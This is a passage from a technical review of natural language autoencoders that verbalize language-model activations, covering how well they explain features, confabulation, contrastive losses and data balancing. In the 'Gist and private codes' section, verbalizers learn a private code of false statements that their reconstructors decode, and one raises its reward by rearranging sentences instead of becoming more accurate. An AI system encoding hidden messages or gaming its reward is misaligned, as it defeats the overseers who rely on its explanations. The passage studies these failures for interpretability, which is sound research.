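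Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested whether this training makes descriptions more specific. They retrained three such autoencoders and had a judge model answer questions from the descriptions. For each question, they compared the judge's probability of the right answer when it used the right description with that probability when it used the description of a closely related text that had a different answer. The score was the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a description that stated only what the two texts had in common would score zero. Scores rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4, so the right description typically made the right answer about 3 to 11 times as likely, up from about 2 to 3 times.

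The descriptions also depend on the vector, not just the surrounding text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that others had designed to hint at a secret word without saying it. On identical prompts, the verbalizer named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent, a difference that a default answer couldn't produce.

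### Gist and private codes

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) argues that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description's individual claims are right. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, and checked whether reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2 percent of them, yet the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing the descriptions made little difference, but masking their content words ruined the score, so the score depended mostly on their general subject.

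The 2 percent is a lower bound, since the test often misses claims that matter. But the figure suggests that reconstruction mainly rules out descriptions that are vague about the subject. For decoder directions, two features with a cosine similarity of 0.5 could share a description at an average error of 0.25, and an explainer might give them the same one despite that error.

An explainer can also get a high score by using a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders, each with a verbalizer and a reconstructor, on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts were fully known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer came to state wrong facts that the reconstructor had learned to decode. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same texts, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements kept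 their effect. A strong penalty on common descriptions has a similar weakness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Those tests would detect a code based on unusual wording, but they could miss one based on false claims, which remain after paraphrasing. A separately trained reconstructor is a better check for hidden codes.

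Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction, but the reward went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and the claim-by-claim test showed no improvement. Training the language model itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations did work, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to describe the features of a finished model.

### Balanced data and contrastive losses

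A simpler idea is to limit how many training features can have the same description. In McCann's corpus, a limit of ten would remove 91 of the 101 features labeled "plural nouns", which would probably do little harm.

However, balancing can replace a vague default with a false one. In the earlier invented example about software features, "technical terms" has a probability of 0.20 and each of eight specific descriptions has 0.10. If developers remove three quarters of the "technical terms" pairs, its probability falls to about 0.06 and the others rise to about 0.12. The explainer then gives all of these features one specific description, such as "database queries," which is correct for about 10 percent of them, whereas "technical terms" was vague but true of software features.

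Zhao and colleagues removed near-duplicate texts from their data and sampled equally from six kinds of text. They didn't train a model without these steps, so the effect of the steps is unknown. Equal sampling balanced the sources of the texts rather than the wording of the target descriptions. Neither He and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues compare balanced with unbalanced descriptions.

A contrastive loss would compare features with one another during training. For a batch of $N$ features, one version is

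$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{p(D_i \mid \mathbf{v}_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(D_i \mid \mathbf{v}_j)}.$$

The loss is low when description $D_i$ is much more likely for its own feature than for the others, and it equals $\log N$ when the description is equally likely for all $N$ features. It adapts inverted softmax, a retrieval method, for use as a training objective.

The loss is less useful when the same description fits several features. If a hundred features in a batch are all correctly labeled "plural nouns", their average loss can't fall below $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Comparing these features with one another only pushes their probabilities for "plural nouns" toward the same value, which could be high or low. Leaving features with matching descriptions out of the sum would remove this limit. The loss also depends only on ratios between probabilities, so developers would need to combine it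 with cross-entropy to make the right description likely.

The preference training used by He and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues compares two descriptions of the same input, so it is contrastive in a narrower sense. Reconstruction compares different inputs indirectly, because giving them the same description causes reconstruction error. None of the three groups tests a loss that compares features directly.

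### Invented detail

Training that rewards specific descriptions can also produce specific false claims. Lek and colleagues checked descriptions from the released autoencoders for four open models against the texts behind the activations, and found that between 76 and 93 percent of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted. In the three autoencoders they retrained, the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, but false claims and writing defects also became more common.

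In one case, the text gave a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reported that the text was revealing someone's real name. But it offered three wrong names, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", so a vaguer description would have been more accurate.

The percentages probably overstate the problem. The judge saw only the text before the activation, so it would count a correct statement about what the model expected next as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who worked with different models, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. They also found that specific claims were less reliable than claims about general themes. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned.

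Asking an explainer for a detail can also lead it to invent one. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on one-sentence patient summaries. When asked for the patient's name, question-answering explainers made one up in 87 to 99 percent of cases. The reconstruction method did so in 6 percent of cases before preference training and 10 percent after. Preference training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96 to 70 percent, the same accuracy the answering model achieved with no information.

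For SAE features, activation scores penalize invented details only if including them stops the generated texts from activating the feature. "Royal Navy" in the shipbuilding description could be a real condition or a harmless addition, and the description could get a perfect generative accuracy either way. Testing whether texts about other navies' ships also activate the feature would show which it is.

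Penalizing false claims can make descriptions vague again. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became "vague and hedgy". Training for 500 steps without the judge and 50 with it made the claims substantially more accurate. Performance clearly fell on only one test, recognizing concepts that the researchers had injected into the model as vectors, which is the test most similar to describing an SAE feature.
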